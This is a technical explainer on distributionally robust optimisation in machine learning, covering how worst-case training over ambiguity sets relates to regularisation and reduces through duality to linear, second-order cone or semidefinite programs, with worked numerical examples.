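# Distributionally robust optimisation in machine learning: how it regularises, and why it often reduces to convex programs solvable in polynomial time

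## Training against the worst plausible distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making decisions without knowing exactly which probability distribution produced the data. In machine learning, the decision is which parameters to give a model. The user fixes a set of distributions close to the data, then trains the model to keep its expected loss low under the worst distribution in that set. The method has its roots in statistics, operations research and control theory. Two properties explain much of its appeal in machine learning. First, the worst-case expected loss often equals, or comes close to, the ordinary training loss plus a penalty that practitioners already use. Second, even when the set contains infinitely many distributions, the training problem often reduces to a convex program of finite size that can be solved in polynomial time.

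### Empirical risk minimisation and overfitting

Supervised learning starts from N training samples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N), each an input with its correct output. The samples are independent draws from an unknown distribution P. A model with parameters w predicts an output from each input, and a loss ℓ(w; x, y) measures how bad the prediction is. The goal is a small expected loss under P. Since P is unknown, the usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the samples instead:

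minimise over w: (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

This average is the expected loss under the empirical distribution, which places weight 1/N on each sample. DRO usually takes the empirical distribution as its nominal distribution, the centre of its set of distributions. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also consider nominal distributions of a fixed shape, such as a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from the samples.

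Five samples and a line through the origin with slope 2 will serve as the running example.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Output y | 2 | −1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Prediction 2x | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Residual y − 2x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The absolute losses are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with mean 2 and variance 2 (dividing by N = 5). The mean squared loss is 6. For the absolute loss, slope 2 is an ERM solution, as is every slope between 1 and 2, since they all have a mean loss of 2. For the squared loss, ERM gives slope 1.5, with a mean loss of 5.5.

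Deleting the fifth sample raises the least-squares slope from 1.5 to 2.5. A fit that depends this heavily on which samples were drawn will tend to overfit, meaning that it does worse on new data than on the training data.

Part of this gap is systematic, and Kuhn and colleagues explain it under the name "optimizer's curse". Fix a w before seeing any data, and its training loss is right on average: over many possible training sets, it equals the true expected loss. ERM, however, chooses w after the data arrive, and it chooses whichever w has the lowest training loss. Write L̂ for the training loss, L for the true expected loss and ŵ for the ERM solution. Then

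E[L̂(ŵ)] ≤ min over w of L(w) ≤ L(ŵ)

The training loss is on average no higher than the lowest true loss any model in the class could reach, and the trained model's true loss is never below that value. Collecting more samples narrows the gap between the training loss and the true loss, but a better estimate of P from the same samples can narrow it only up to a point.

The standard remedy is regularisation, which *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) describes as minimising the training loss plus a penalty for complexity, typically a norm of w. Adding w² to the mean squared loss of the five samples lowers the best slope from 1.5 to 1. Learning theory usually justifies the penalty on the grounds that it implicitly restricts the models training can choose, and so controls the difference between training and test error. This doesn't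 explain why the penalty should have one form rather than another. In DRO, the form of the penalty follows from which distributions the model should withstand.

### The distributionally robust problem

Let 𝒫 be the ambiguity set, the set of distributions against which the model must perform well. The DRO problem is

minimise over w: sup over Q in 𝒫 of E_Q[ℓ(w; x, y)]

where "sup" is the largest value, or the limit of ever larger values if no single distribution attains it. For a fixed w this supremum is the worst-case loss, and computing it is the inner problem. If 𝒫 contains the true distribution P, the worst-case loss of every model is at least its true loss. The optimal value of the DRO problem is then an upper bound on the trained model's expected loss on new data, where the ERM value tends to be too low.

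Two older frameworks are extreme cases of DRO. Stochastic programming, which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955, minimises the expected loss under one distribution that the user assumes is known; ERM is the case where that distribution is the empirical one. Robust optimisation, which Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities and minimises the loss at the worst single outcome in a set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* that DRO reduces to stochastic programming if 𝒫 contains only the true distribution. It reduces to robust optimisation if 𝒫 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, because the worst distribution can then put all its weight on the worst outcome.

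The approach goes back to Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), which studies a newsvendor who must order stock before knowing the demand. The newsvendor knows only the mean and variance of demand, and Scarf looked for the order quantity with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra call him "arguably the first" to take such an approach.

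For decades most work used sets of this kind, which fix a few moments (averages such as the mean or the variance). The field got its name only in 2010, from Delage and Ye. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann write in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) that researchers then became dissatisfied with moment sets, because very different distributions can share the same moments and a user with plenty of data could rule many of them out. They turned instead to neighbourhoods of the empirical distribution. The main families today are sets that fix means and covariances, sets that reweight the samples and sets that move them. The link to penalties was known before it was used in DRO. According to Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, El Ghaoui and Lebret, who worked in robust optimisation in the 1990s, were apparently the first to find it, when they showed that least squares against worst-case errors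 in the data matrix is equivalent to a classical form of regularisation.

### Convex programs and polynomial time

A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A function f is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points, that is, if

f(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θ f(u) + (1 − θ) f(v)

for all u and v and every θ between 0 and 1. Minimising a convex function over a convex set is a convex program, for which Boyd and Vandenberghe (2004), in *Convex Optimization*, wrote the standard textbook. The attraction is that a local minimum of a convex program is always a global one. DRO leads mostly to three types.

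A linear program has a linear objective and finitely many linear equations or inequalities as constraints. ERM with the absolute loss can be written as one. For the five samples, we introduce a variable tᵢ for each loss and minimise (t₁ + … + t₅)/5 subject to −tᵢ ≤ yᵢ − wxᵢ ≤ tᵢ. This program has six variables and ten inequalities.

A second-order cone program can also have constraints of the form ‖F(z)‖₂ ≤ h(z), where ‖·‖₂ is the Euclidean length and F and h are affine (linear plus a constant) in the variables z. Least squares can be written this way, by minimising a variable t subject to the vector of residuals having length at most t.

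A semidefinite program can require a symmetric matrix whose entries are affine in the variables to be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), this condition is equivalent to the second-order cone constraint ‖(a − c, 2b)‖₂ ≤ a + c. *Square-root comparison, Turnpike, and exact semidefinite feasibility* (Elder, 2026) uses this equivalence to convert between the two kinds of constraint. Second-order cone constraints generally cannot express the condition for larger matrices. Every linear program is a second-order cone program, and every second-order cone program is a semidefinite program. The more general types usually take more computation to solve.

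An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in n, the length of its input in bits. Doubling n multiplies a bound of n³ by eight but squares a bound of 2ⁿ.

Linear programs can be solved in strongly polynomial time, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations is bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints. In the first two polynomial-time algorithms, Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 and Karmarkar's interior point method of 1984, the number of operations can also grow with the number of digits in the data. Huiberts explains this dependence for the ellipsoid method in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (Dadush, Koh and colleagues, 2026) still listed removing it as an outstanding open question.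 OpenAI settled the question the following month with a strongly polynomial algorithm, as Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

*Sums of squares in polynomial time* (Gärtner, Magron and Vallentin, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for semidefinite programs. Suppose we know a feasible point, a ball of radius r around it that stays inside the feasible set, and a ball of radius R that contains the whole set (both measured within the linear constraints). Then an algorithm can come within ε of the optimal value in time polynomial in the size of the data, log(R/r) and log(1/ε). Whether semidefinite programs can be solved exactly in polynomial time remains unknown, and Elder shows that the new algorithm for linear programs does not settle the question. One difficulty is that the exact solution can be irrational even when all the data are whole numbers.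 For example, the matrix with rows (2, z) and (z, 1) is positive semidefinite exactly when z² ≤ 2, so the largest feasible z is √2.

The difference hardly matters for training a model, since the data never justify estimating a slope to ten digits. But "solvable in polynomial time" means solvable exactly only for linear programs. For the other two types, it means solvable to any chosen accuracy, under mild conditions on the feasible set.

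### Convexity survives the worst case, but does not solve it

Suppose the loss is convex in w, as the absolute and squared losses of a linear model are. Write F(w) for the worst-case loss, and assume it is finite. For any parameters u and v, any θ between 0 and 1 and any Q in 𝒫,

E_Q[ℓ(θu + (1 − θ)v)] ≤ θ E_Q[ℓ(u)] + (1 − θ) E_Q[ℓ(v)] ≤ θ F(u) + (1 − θ) F(v)

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so taking the supremum of the left-hand side over Q gives F(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θ F(u) + (1 − θ) F(v).

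So F is convex. The proof works for any set of distributions 𝒫, convex or not. This is an instance of the rule that the pointwise maximum of convex functions is convex, which an online textbook from eCampusOntario describes as one of the most powerful ways to prove convexity.

This is less useful than it looks, because an algorithm that minimises F needs at least the value of F at the current w, and usually a direction of descent too. Computing each value means solving an inner problem whose unknown is a whole probability distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe this inner problem as typically having infinitely many variables and only finitely many constraints. In the running example, if the worst distribution may place weight anywhere in the plane of inputs and outputs, the unknowns are the weights at every point of that plane.

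The expected loss E_Q[ℓ] is linear in Q, so the difficulty is the problem's size, not its curvature. Replacing the plane with a fine grid would give an ordinary linear program if the constraints on Q are also linear, but a grid is practical only in very low dimension. With twenty input features and ten grid values for each, it has 10²⁰ points. DRO is practical when the worst-case loss can be computed without listing candidate distributions. This is possible for many combinations of loss and ambiguity set, but some remain computationally hard.

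### Conjugates, dual norms and Lipschitz moduli

The formulas for worst-case losses use a small vocabulary from convex analysis. The convex conjugate of a function f is

f*(y) = sup over z of (y·z − f(z))

For f(z) = (z − 1)² and y = 2, the expression 2z − (z − 1)² is largest at z = 2, where it equals 3, so f*(2) = 3. The line 2z − 3 touches the curve (z − 1)² at z = 2 and lies below it everywhere else. *Lecture 4* (2026), from a course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, explains that, in general, y·z − f*(y) is the tightest affine lower bound on f with slope y. Conjugates are useful in DRO because inner problems often contain the maximum of a linear term minus a convex one, and the conjugate replaces that maximum with a formula.

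The dual norm measures how much a linear function can change when its input moves a unit distance. For a norm ‖·‖ on the data, the dual norm of a vector v is the largest inner product v·x over all x with ‖x‖ ≤ 1. Let v = (3, −4), and measure the data by the largest absolute coordinate, so that each coordinate may move by up to 1. The inner product is largest at x = (1, −1), where it equals 3 + 4 = 7, the sum of the absolute entries of v. If the data are measured by Euclidean length instead, the dual norm is also Euclidean length and equals 5. The choice of norm on the data therefore fixes a norm on the parameters.

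The Lipschitz modulus of a function is the steepest rate at which it can change, defined as the supremum of |f(z) − f(z′)| / ‖z − z′‖ over all pairs of distinct points. The absolute value has modulus 1. The square has no finite modulus on the whole line because its slope grows without bound. It rises by 7 between z = 3 and z = 4 but by 201 between z = 100 and z = 101. For a linear model with the absolute loss, the modulus with respect to the input is the modulus of the absolute value times the dual norm of w. In the running example, where the slope is 2, this is 1 × 2 = 2, so moving an input by one unit changes its loss by at most 2.

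## How duality turns a search over distributions into a finite problem

Fix the parameters w, write z = (x, y) for a data point and ℓ(z) for its loss, and let S be the set of possible data points. Linear programming duality replaces the inner problem's search over distributions with a problem in a few real numbers, in four steps:

1. Write the inner problem as a linear program whose unknown is the distribution.
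2. Pass to the dual program, which has finitely many variables and one inequality for every z in S.
3. Combine these inequalities into a single maximum over z.
4. Replace that maximum with a formula or with finitely many convex constraints, and minimise over w at the same time.

As a running example, let the loss be z² and let the ambiguity set contain every distribution of the number z on [0, 4] with mean 2.

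### A linear program over distributions

Take an ambiguity set that fixes m averages, so that E_Q[gᵢ(z)] = μᵢ for i = 1, …, m. The inner problem is

maximise over Q ≥ 0: ∫ ℓ(z) dQ(z)

subject to ∫ dQ(z) = 1 and ∫ gᵢ(z) dQ(z) = μᵢ for i = 1, …, m

Q assigns a nonnegative mass to each part of S, and the first constraint makes the total mass 1. The objective and all m + 1 constraints are linear in Q even when the loss is nonlinear, so this is a linear program. It has infinitely many variables if S is infinite.

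The example has m = 1 and g(z) = z. Putting all the mass at 2 gives an expected loss of 4, the uniform distribution gives 16/3, and half the mass at each end gives 8. Each distribution we try gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. To show that no distribution gives more than 8, we need an upper bound.

### The dual program and weak duality

Choose numbers λ₀, λ₁, …, λ_m for which

λ₀ + λ₁g₁(z) + … + λ_m g_m(z) ≥ ℓ(z) for every z in S

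and take the expectation of both sides under any Q in the ambiguity set. Since Q has the prescribed averages,

E_Q[ℓ(z)] ≤ λ₀ + λ₁μ₁ + … + λ_m μ_m

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so it is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, a result called weak duality. The proof assumes only that the expectations exist, not convexity or continuity. The dual program minimises the right-hand side over all λ that satisfy the inequalities. It has m + 1 variables and, if S is infinite, infinitely many constraints, which makes it a semi-infinite program.

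In the example, the dual variables describe a line λ₀ + λz that must stay on or above the parabola z² on [0, 4], and the bound is the line's height at the mean, z = 2. The line 4z qualifies because 4z − z² = z(4 − z) is nonnegative on the interval. Its height at the mean is 8, which is also the expected loss when half the mass is at 0 and half at 4. So the worst-case loss is exactly 8, and both the distribution and the line are optimal. Kuhn and colleagues derive a series of classical inequalities the same way, by finding a distribution and a dual solution with equal values.

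The gap between the line and the loss is never negative, and its average under the worst distribution is zero. The worst distribution therefore has mass only where the line touches the loss, which in this example is at 0 and 4.

If the averages are uncertain, only the dual objective changes. The term λ₁μ₁ + … + λ_m μ_m becomes the largest value it can take over all the averages the user considers possible. If the mean in the example may lie anywhere between 1 and 2.5, the line 4z is highest at 2.5, and the worst-case loss rises to 10.

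### When the bound is exact

Strong duality means that the best upper bound equals the worst-case loss. It can fail in infinite programs. For example, it fails on the same interval [0, 4] if the loss is 0 at z = 0 and 1 everywhere else, and the mean must be 0. The only distribution with this mean has all its mass at 0, so the worst-case loss is 0. But any line above the loss has height at least 1 at every positive z, and therefore also at 0, so the dual value is 1. Duality fails here because 0 is at the edge of the range of possible means for distributions on [0, 4]. With any larger mean in that range, both values are 1.

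For fixed averages, Kuhn and colleagues use a condition that rules this out. The vector (μ₁, …, μ_m) must lie in the relative interior of the set of averages that distributions on S can produce, and no distribution with finite averages may have an expected loss of −∞. Requirements of this type are known as Slater-type conditions, and *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) describes them as standard for such problems. The duality approach goes back to work by Isii in the early 1960s.

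When the ambiguity set is a ball around a nominal distribution, a positive radius usually provides the necessary slack. For Wasserstein balls, *Conic Programming Reformulations of Two-Stage Distributionally Robust Linear Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2016) proves strong duality at every positive radius if the loss is finite everywhere. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, prove it for any nominal distribution and any loss that is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the loss at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby. The loss with the jump at 0 violates this condition.

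Even under strong duality, there may be no worst distribution. Suppose z is nonnegative with mean 2, and the loss is max(0, z − 1). This loss never exceeds z, so the expected loss is at most 2. A distribution that puts probability 2/M on a large number M and the rest on 0 has an expected loss of 2 − 2/M, which approaches 2 as M grows but never reaches it.

With the loss z², the same distributions have an expected loss of 2M, which grows without limit as M increases. The dual value is also infinite, because no line stays above a parabola for all z ≥ 0. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) use two-point distributions of this kind in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* to show that the loss z² on the whole line has an infinite worst case over a 1-Wasserstein ball of any positive radius.

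### Why a few atoms are enough

The worst distribution in the example has only two atoms (points that carry positive mass), and such a small number is typical. If a distribution has finitely many atoms, but more than m + 1, then its weights outnumber the m + 1 linear equations they satisfy, so we can change the weights along some line without breaking any equation. The expected loss is linear along this line, so there is at least one direction in which it does not fall. We move in that direction until some weight reaches zero, and repeat until at most m + 1 atoms remain. The expected loss is then at least as high as it was at the start.

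For instance, a distribution with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 at the points 0, 2 and 4 has mean 2 and expected loss 6. Moving mass from the middle equally to both ends preserves the mean and raises the expected loss, which reaches 8 when the middle is empty.

The property extends to distributions with infinitely many atoms or none. Henrion, Kružík and Weis (2026), in *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem*, show that restricting the search to distributions with at most m + 1 atoms leaves the optimal value unchanged, provided that the loss is bounded above and the set contains every single-point distribution before we impose the averages. The second condition matters because a set that admits only distributions with a density contains none with atoms.

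The same counting argument applies to Wasserstein balls around N samples. Requiring all of each sample's mass to be assigned gives N equations, and the limit on total transport cost adds one more constraint. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one with at most N + 1 atoms. It moves each sample's mass to a single point, except that it may split one sample's mass between two points.

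A common objection to moment sets is that they produce such sparse worst cases. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) calls these worst cases unrealistic and the resulting bounds very pessimistic, and adds constraints on the shape of the distribution. In Scarf's newsvendor problem, the worst case has just two demand levels. Gao and Kleywegt cite a study by Wang, Glynn and Ye in which the resulting order quantity performed poorly under more likely demand patterns.

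Optimising directly over the positions and weights of m + 1 atoms, without the dual, is also a finite problem, but it is generally not convex because it multiplies weights by positions. In the example, if one atom is fixed at 0 and the other has position b and weight q, the mean constraint is qb = 2. The pairs (q, b) = (1/2, 4) and (3/4, 8/3) both satisfy this constraint, but their midpoint (5/8, 10/3) gives a mean of 25/12. Earlier methods for Wasserstein balls took this approach, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn report that these methods needed considerable computation and could not guarantee a global optimum.

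### From infinitely many inequalities to one maximum

The dual inequalities hold for every z exactly when λ₀ is at least the largest value of ℓ(z) − λ₁g₁(z) − … − λ_m g_m(z). The best λ₀ is equal to that value. Write λ·g(z) for the sum of the terms λᵢgᵢ(z), and λ·μ for the sum of the terms λᵢμᵢ. Under strong duality, the worst-case loss is then

inf over λ of { λ·μ + sup over z in S of [ℓ(z) − λ·g(z)] }

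The supremum is now over a single data point instead of a distribution. The expression in braces is convex in λ for any loss, because it is a supremum of affine functions of λ.

In the example, z² − λz is convex in z, so its maximum over [0, 4] is at an endpoint and equals max(0, 16 − 4λ). We then minimise 2λ + max(0, 16 − 4λ), which falls until λ = 4 and rises afterwards, so its minimum is again 8.

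The calculation was easy because an interval has only two endpoints. Now let z have d coordinates, each between 0 and 4 with mean 2, and let the loss be any convex function. Subtracting λ·z leaves it convex, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. The box has 2^d corners, which is 1,048,576 when d = 20. If the loss is the sum of the squared coordinates, the problem splits into d one-dimensional problems, and the worst-case expected loss is 8d. When the coordinates interact, the problem generally doesn't split this way, and finding the maximising corner is NP-hard even for convex quadratic losses.

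The shape of S matters as much as its dimension. A simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of an interval or a triangle, has only d + 1 corners. The mean determines the probability placed on each corner, and Kuhn and colleagues show that the resulting distribution is the worst one for every convex loss. If the loss is convex in z for every w, the DRO problem reduces to minimising the expected loss under that one distribution.

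### Losses made of concave pieces

The maximum over z is tractable for a large class of losses. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume that S is closed and convex and that the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions,

ℓ(z) = max(ℓ₁(z), …, ℓ_K(z))

A function is concave if its negative is convex, so any local maximum it has over a convex set is global. The whole loss does not have to be concave. The absolute value, for example, is convex, but it is the larger of the affine functions z and −z, and affine functions are both convex and concave.

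Suppose the ambiguity set fixes the mean, so that g(z) = z. The order of two maxima does not matter, so the single condition on λ₀ separates into one condition for each piece:

λ₀ ≥ sup over z in S of [ℓ_k(z) − λ·z] for k = 1, …, K

Each right-hand side is the maximum of a concave function. If S is the whole space, it is by definition the convex conjugate of −ℓ_k at the point −λ. If S is smaller, then under mild conditions it equals

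min over v of { (−ℓ_k)*(−λ − v) + σ(v) }

where σ(v) is the largest inner product v·z over z in S. The minimum is at most λ₀ as soon as one v makes the expression at most λ₀. So we can drop the "min" and add v to the variables of the program, with a separate v for each piece. What remains is a finite convex program. The proof for Wasserstein balls by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn follows the same route, except that the function subtracted from the loss is a multiple of the distance to a sample.

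For an affine piece ℓ_k(z) = a_k·z + b_k and the box [0, 4]^d, the condition becomes

λ₀ ≥ b_k + 4 · Σⱼ max(0, a_kj − λⱼ)

The sum has one term for each of the d coordinates, because we can maximise a linear function over a box by taking the better end of each coordinate separately. Introducing a variable for each max turns the conditions into linear inequalities. With twenty coordinates and two pieces, the linear program has 61 variables and 82 inequalities, and it does not list the box's corners.

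Concave pieces also limit the number of atoms. If the set fixes only the mean, we can merge all atoms at which the same piece is largest into one atom at their weighted average. The mean stays the same and, by concavity, the expected loss does not fall. This argument, described by Kuhn and colleagues, shows that K atoms are enough whenever a worst distribution exists. With a single concave piece, all the mass moves to the mean.

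### Convex in the parameters, concave in the data

Solving the full DRO problem involves two conditions on the loss. If the loss is convex in w for each fixed data point, the minimisation over w is a convex problem. If it is piecewise concave in z for each fixed w, the maximum over data points is computable. A loss can satisfy one condition without the other, as two losses of a linear model show.

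| Loss | As a function of w | As a function of z = (x, y) | Finitely many concave pieces in z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, \|y − w·x\| | Convex | Convex | Yes: y − w·x and w·x − y |
| Squared, (y − w·x)² | Convex | Convex | No |

The squared loss can still be handled. If the loss and the functions gᵢ are quadratic and S is an ellipsoid or the whole space, the S-lemma turns the inequalities for all z into a semidefinite constraint without requiring concavity. This depends on the quadratic structure, not on convexity in w.

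Because ℓ(w; z) is convex in w, we can merge the two minimisations into one convex program over w and λ. For each fixed z, the expression λ·μ + ℓ(w; z) − λ·g(z) is jointly convex in w and λ, so its supremum over z is also jointly convex.

Take the five samples of the running example, whose inputs range from −2 to 2 with mean 0 and whose outputs range from −1 to 6 with mean 2. Let the ambiguity set contain all distributions on this rectangle with the same two means. For the absolute loss, the DRO problem is

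minimise over w, λ₀, λ₁, λ₂: λ₀ + 2λ₂

subject to

λ₀ ≥ 2|w + λ₁| + max(λ₂ − 1, 6 − 6λ₂)

λ₀ ≥ 2|w − λ₁| + max(λ₂ + 1, −6 − 6λ₂)

The two constraints come from the pieces y − wx and wx − y. Each constraint splits into four linear inequalities, so the problem is a linear program.

With the slope fixed at 2, the optimal dual function is 5 + x/2 + y, whose average is 7. The distribution with half its mass at (−2, 5), where the loss is 9, and half at (2, −1), where the loss is 5, attains this value. The same slope has a training loss of only 2. Minimising over w as well gives slope 0, with a worst-case loss of 22/7, about 3.14.

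The ambiguity set causes this extreme caution because fixing the two means leaves open whether outputs rise or fall with inputs, so any slope other than 0 could have the wrong sign. The average of x·y is 3 in the samples but −6 in the worst distribution for slope 2. A set that also fixed this average at 3 would exclude that distribution.

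## Sets defined by means and covariances

Fixing the covariances of the five samples as well as their means determines whether outputs rise or fall with inputs, which the means alone left open. The ambiguity set now contains every distribution of z = (x, y) on the whole space with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ. For the five samples, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 2, the outputs have mean 2 and variance 6, and the covariance is 3.

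### The worst mean absolute residual

With slope 2, the residual e = y − 2x has mean 2 and variance 2 under every distribution in the set, so E[e²] = 2² + 2 = 6. Expanding the inequality (|e| − √6)² ≥ 0 gives

|e| ≤ (e² + 6) / (2√6)

and taking expectations gives E|e| ≤ 12/(2√6) = √6 ≈ 2.449. The two sides of the inequality are equal only at e = √6 and e = −√6, so a distribution that reaches the bound must have all its mass at those two points. A mean of 2 requires probability (1 + 2/√6)/2 ≈ 0.908 at √6 and 0.092 at −√6. The variance is then 6 − 4 = 2, as required. The worst mean absolute residual is therefore √6, compared with 2 in the samples.

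This is a distribution of the residual e, while the ambiguity set contains distributions of (x, y). But every residual distribution with the right mean and variance comes from some member of the set. In one such member, x and y depend linearly on e, with the right covariances with e, plus independent noise whose covariance is the rest of Σ.

By the same argument, the worst mean absolute residual for any slope w is the root mean squared residual, √(10 − 6w + 2w²), which is smallest at w = 1.5, where it equals √5.5 ≈ 2.345. So training with the absolute loss against this set gives the same slope as ordinary least squares. For the squared loss, the set changes nothing, because all the distributions in it have the same expected loss at each w.

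### A quadratic above each affine piece

In the dual program, a function built from the prescribed averages must lie above the loss. When those averages are means and covariances, the function is quadratic. Write u = z − μ and

q(u) = c + g·u + uᵀΛu

where c is a number, g a vector and Λ a symmetric matrix. The expectation of q is c + ⟨Λ, Σ⟩, where ⟨Λ, Σ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

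Suppose the loss is the largest of K affine functions a_k·u + b_k. Then q lies above the loss exactly when, for each k,

uᵀΛu + (g − a_k)·u + c − b_k ≥ 0 for every u

The left-hand side equals (u, 1)ᵀ M_k (u, 1), where M_k is the symmetric matrix with blocks

| | |
|---|---|
| Λ | (g − a_k)/2 |
| (g − a_k)ᵀ/2 | c − b_k |

If M_k is positive semidefinite, the inequality clearly holds. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds for every u, and take any vector (v, t) with t ≠ 0. Then (v, t)ᵀ M_k (v, t) is t² times the left-hand side at u = v/t, so it is nonnegative. The case t = 0 follows by continuity. One matrix inequality thus replaces infinitely many scalar ones, and the inner problem becomes the semidefinite program

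minimise over c, g, Λ: c + ⟨Λ, Σ⟩

subject to M_k positive semidefinite for k = 1, …, K

If Σ is positive definite, strong duality holds and the program gives the exact worst-case loss. For a linear model with the absolute loss, a_k and b_k are affine in w, so we can minimise over w in the same program. In the residual example, the optimal quadratic minus the piece e is (e − √6)²/(2√6), which is zero only at √6, one of the two atoms of the worst distribution.

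### When the moments are only estimates

The true mean and covariance are rarely known. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, let both vary within a confidence region around the sample mean μ̂ and sample covariance Σ̂. Their set contains every distribution on S with

(E[z] − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (E[z] − μ̂) ≤ γ₁

E[(z − μ̂)(z − μ̂)ᵀ] ⪯ γ₂ Σ̂

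where A ⪯ B means that B − A is positive semidefinite. The first condition keeps the mean within √γ₁ standard deviations of the sample mean in every direction. The second limits the mean squared deviation from μ̂, again in every direction, to γ₂ times the sample variance.

If we apply this set to the residuals alone, with γ₁ = 0.02 and γ₂ = 1.1, the mean can lie between 1.8 and 2.2, and the mean squared deviation from 2 can be at most 2.2. Since e² = (e − 2)² + 4e − 4, the mean squared residual is at most 2.2 + 8.8 − 4 = 7. The largest possible mean absolute residual rises from √6 to √7 ≈ 2.646. A distribution on ±√7 with mean 2.2 attains this value.

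How large γ₁ and γ₂ must be depends on the number of samples, N. If the data lie in a bounded region, γ₁ of order 1/N and γ₂ − 1 of order 1/√N are enough for the set to contain the true distribution with any chosen probability below 1, according to Delage (2011), in *Untying the Knot between a Stochastic Program and its Distribution*.

The semidefinite program barely changes. Its objective becomes

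c + √γ₁ · ‖Σ̂^{1/2} g‖₂ + γ₂ ⟨Λ, Σ̂⟩

and Λ must now be positive semidefinite, because the set bounds the spread only from above. This restriction on Λ helps when S is smaller than the whole space. The quadratic can't curve downwards, so its difference from an affine piece is convex, and we can minimise that difference over a convex S. Delage notes that the problem remains a semidefinite program when S is a polygon or an ellipsoid. *On the Semidefinite Representability of Continuous Quadratic Submodular Minimization* (2025) uses a set of this kind on the unit cube, with losses made of concave quadratic pieces. If the covariances were fixed exactly, Λ could have negative eigenvalues, and checking the inequality over a cube would be NP-hard in general.

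Early evidence for the method came from portfolio selection. Delage ran 300 experiments with the prices of 30 stocks from 1992 to 2007, comparing the robust portfolio with one that maximised expected utility under the empirical distribution. The robust portfolio did better 79% of the time. Stock returns are a favourable test for a cautious method because their distribution changes over time, so the empirical distribution may describe the future badly even with many samples.

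Wiesemann, Kuhn and Sim (2014) give tractability conditions that cover many more sets. The user may impose linear equations on the means and specify how much probability falls in certain regions, called confidence sets. These regions must be describable by linear, second-order cone or semidefinite constraints, and any two must be disjoint or have one strictly inside the other. If the loss is also convex in w and is a maximum of finitely many suitable concave functions of z, the DRO problem reduces to a finite convex program.

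Adding auxiliary variables lets equations for means express more kinds of constraint. To limit the average of |e − 2| to 1.2, its value in the running example, we add a variable v that is always at least |e − 2| and require its mean to be 1.2. *Distributionally Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Process with Moment-based Ambiguity* (2019) does the same for the uncertain probabilities and rewards of a sequential decision problem. With the mean also fixed at 2, but not the variance, the worst mean absolute residual is 2 + 1.2 = 3.2. This is higher than √6 because a limit on the average deviation allows a tiny probability p to be placed at a distance proportional to 1/p, where it adds a fixed amount to the mean absolute residual. With a variance of 2, the distance from the mean can be at most √(2/p), so its contribution shrinks to zero with p.

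### The minimax probability machine

For the absolute loss, known covariances gave least squares with no separate penalty on the weights, but in classification they do give a penalty. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, in *Minimax Probability Machine*, assume only that the two classes have known means μ₁ and μ₂ and known covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂. A linear classifier assigns x to class 1 if w·x > b and to class 2 if w·x < b. The method chooses w and b to minimise the larger of the two classes' worst-case error probabilities.

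For class 1, let

s = (w·μ₁ − b) / √(wᵀΣ₁w)

be the distance from the mean score to the threshold, in standard deviations, and assume it is positive. Let t be the score after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. An error means t ≤ −s. The quadratic (1 − st)²/(1 + s²)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever t ≤ −s. Its expectation therefore bounds the error probability, and since t has mean 0 and variance 1,

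P(error) ≤ (1 + s²)/(1 + s²)² = 1/(1 + s²)

The distribution that puts probability 1/(1 + s²) at t = −s and the rest at t = 1/s attains the bound. At two standard deviations the worst-case error is 20%, compared with about 2.3% for a Gaussian.

Minimising the worst-case error therefore means making s as large as possible for both classes at once:

w·μ₁ − b ≥ s√(wᵀΣ₁w) and b − w·μ₂ ≥ s√(wᵀΣ₂w)

Adding the two inequalities eliminates b. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes nothing, so we can set w·(μ₁ − μ₂) = 1. What remains is

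minimise over w: √(wᵀΣ₁w) + √(wᵀΣ₂w)

subject to w·(μ₁ − μ₂) = 1

Each square root is the Euclidean norm of Σ^{1/2}w, so this is a second-order cone program. The best s is the reciprocal of its optimal value. The term √(wᵀΣw) penalises weight in directions where a class varies a lot. If Σ is a multiple of the identity, the penalty is a multiple of the Euclidean norm of w.

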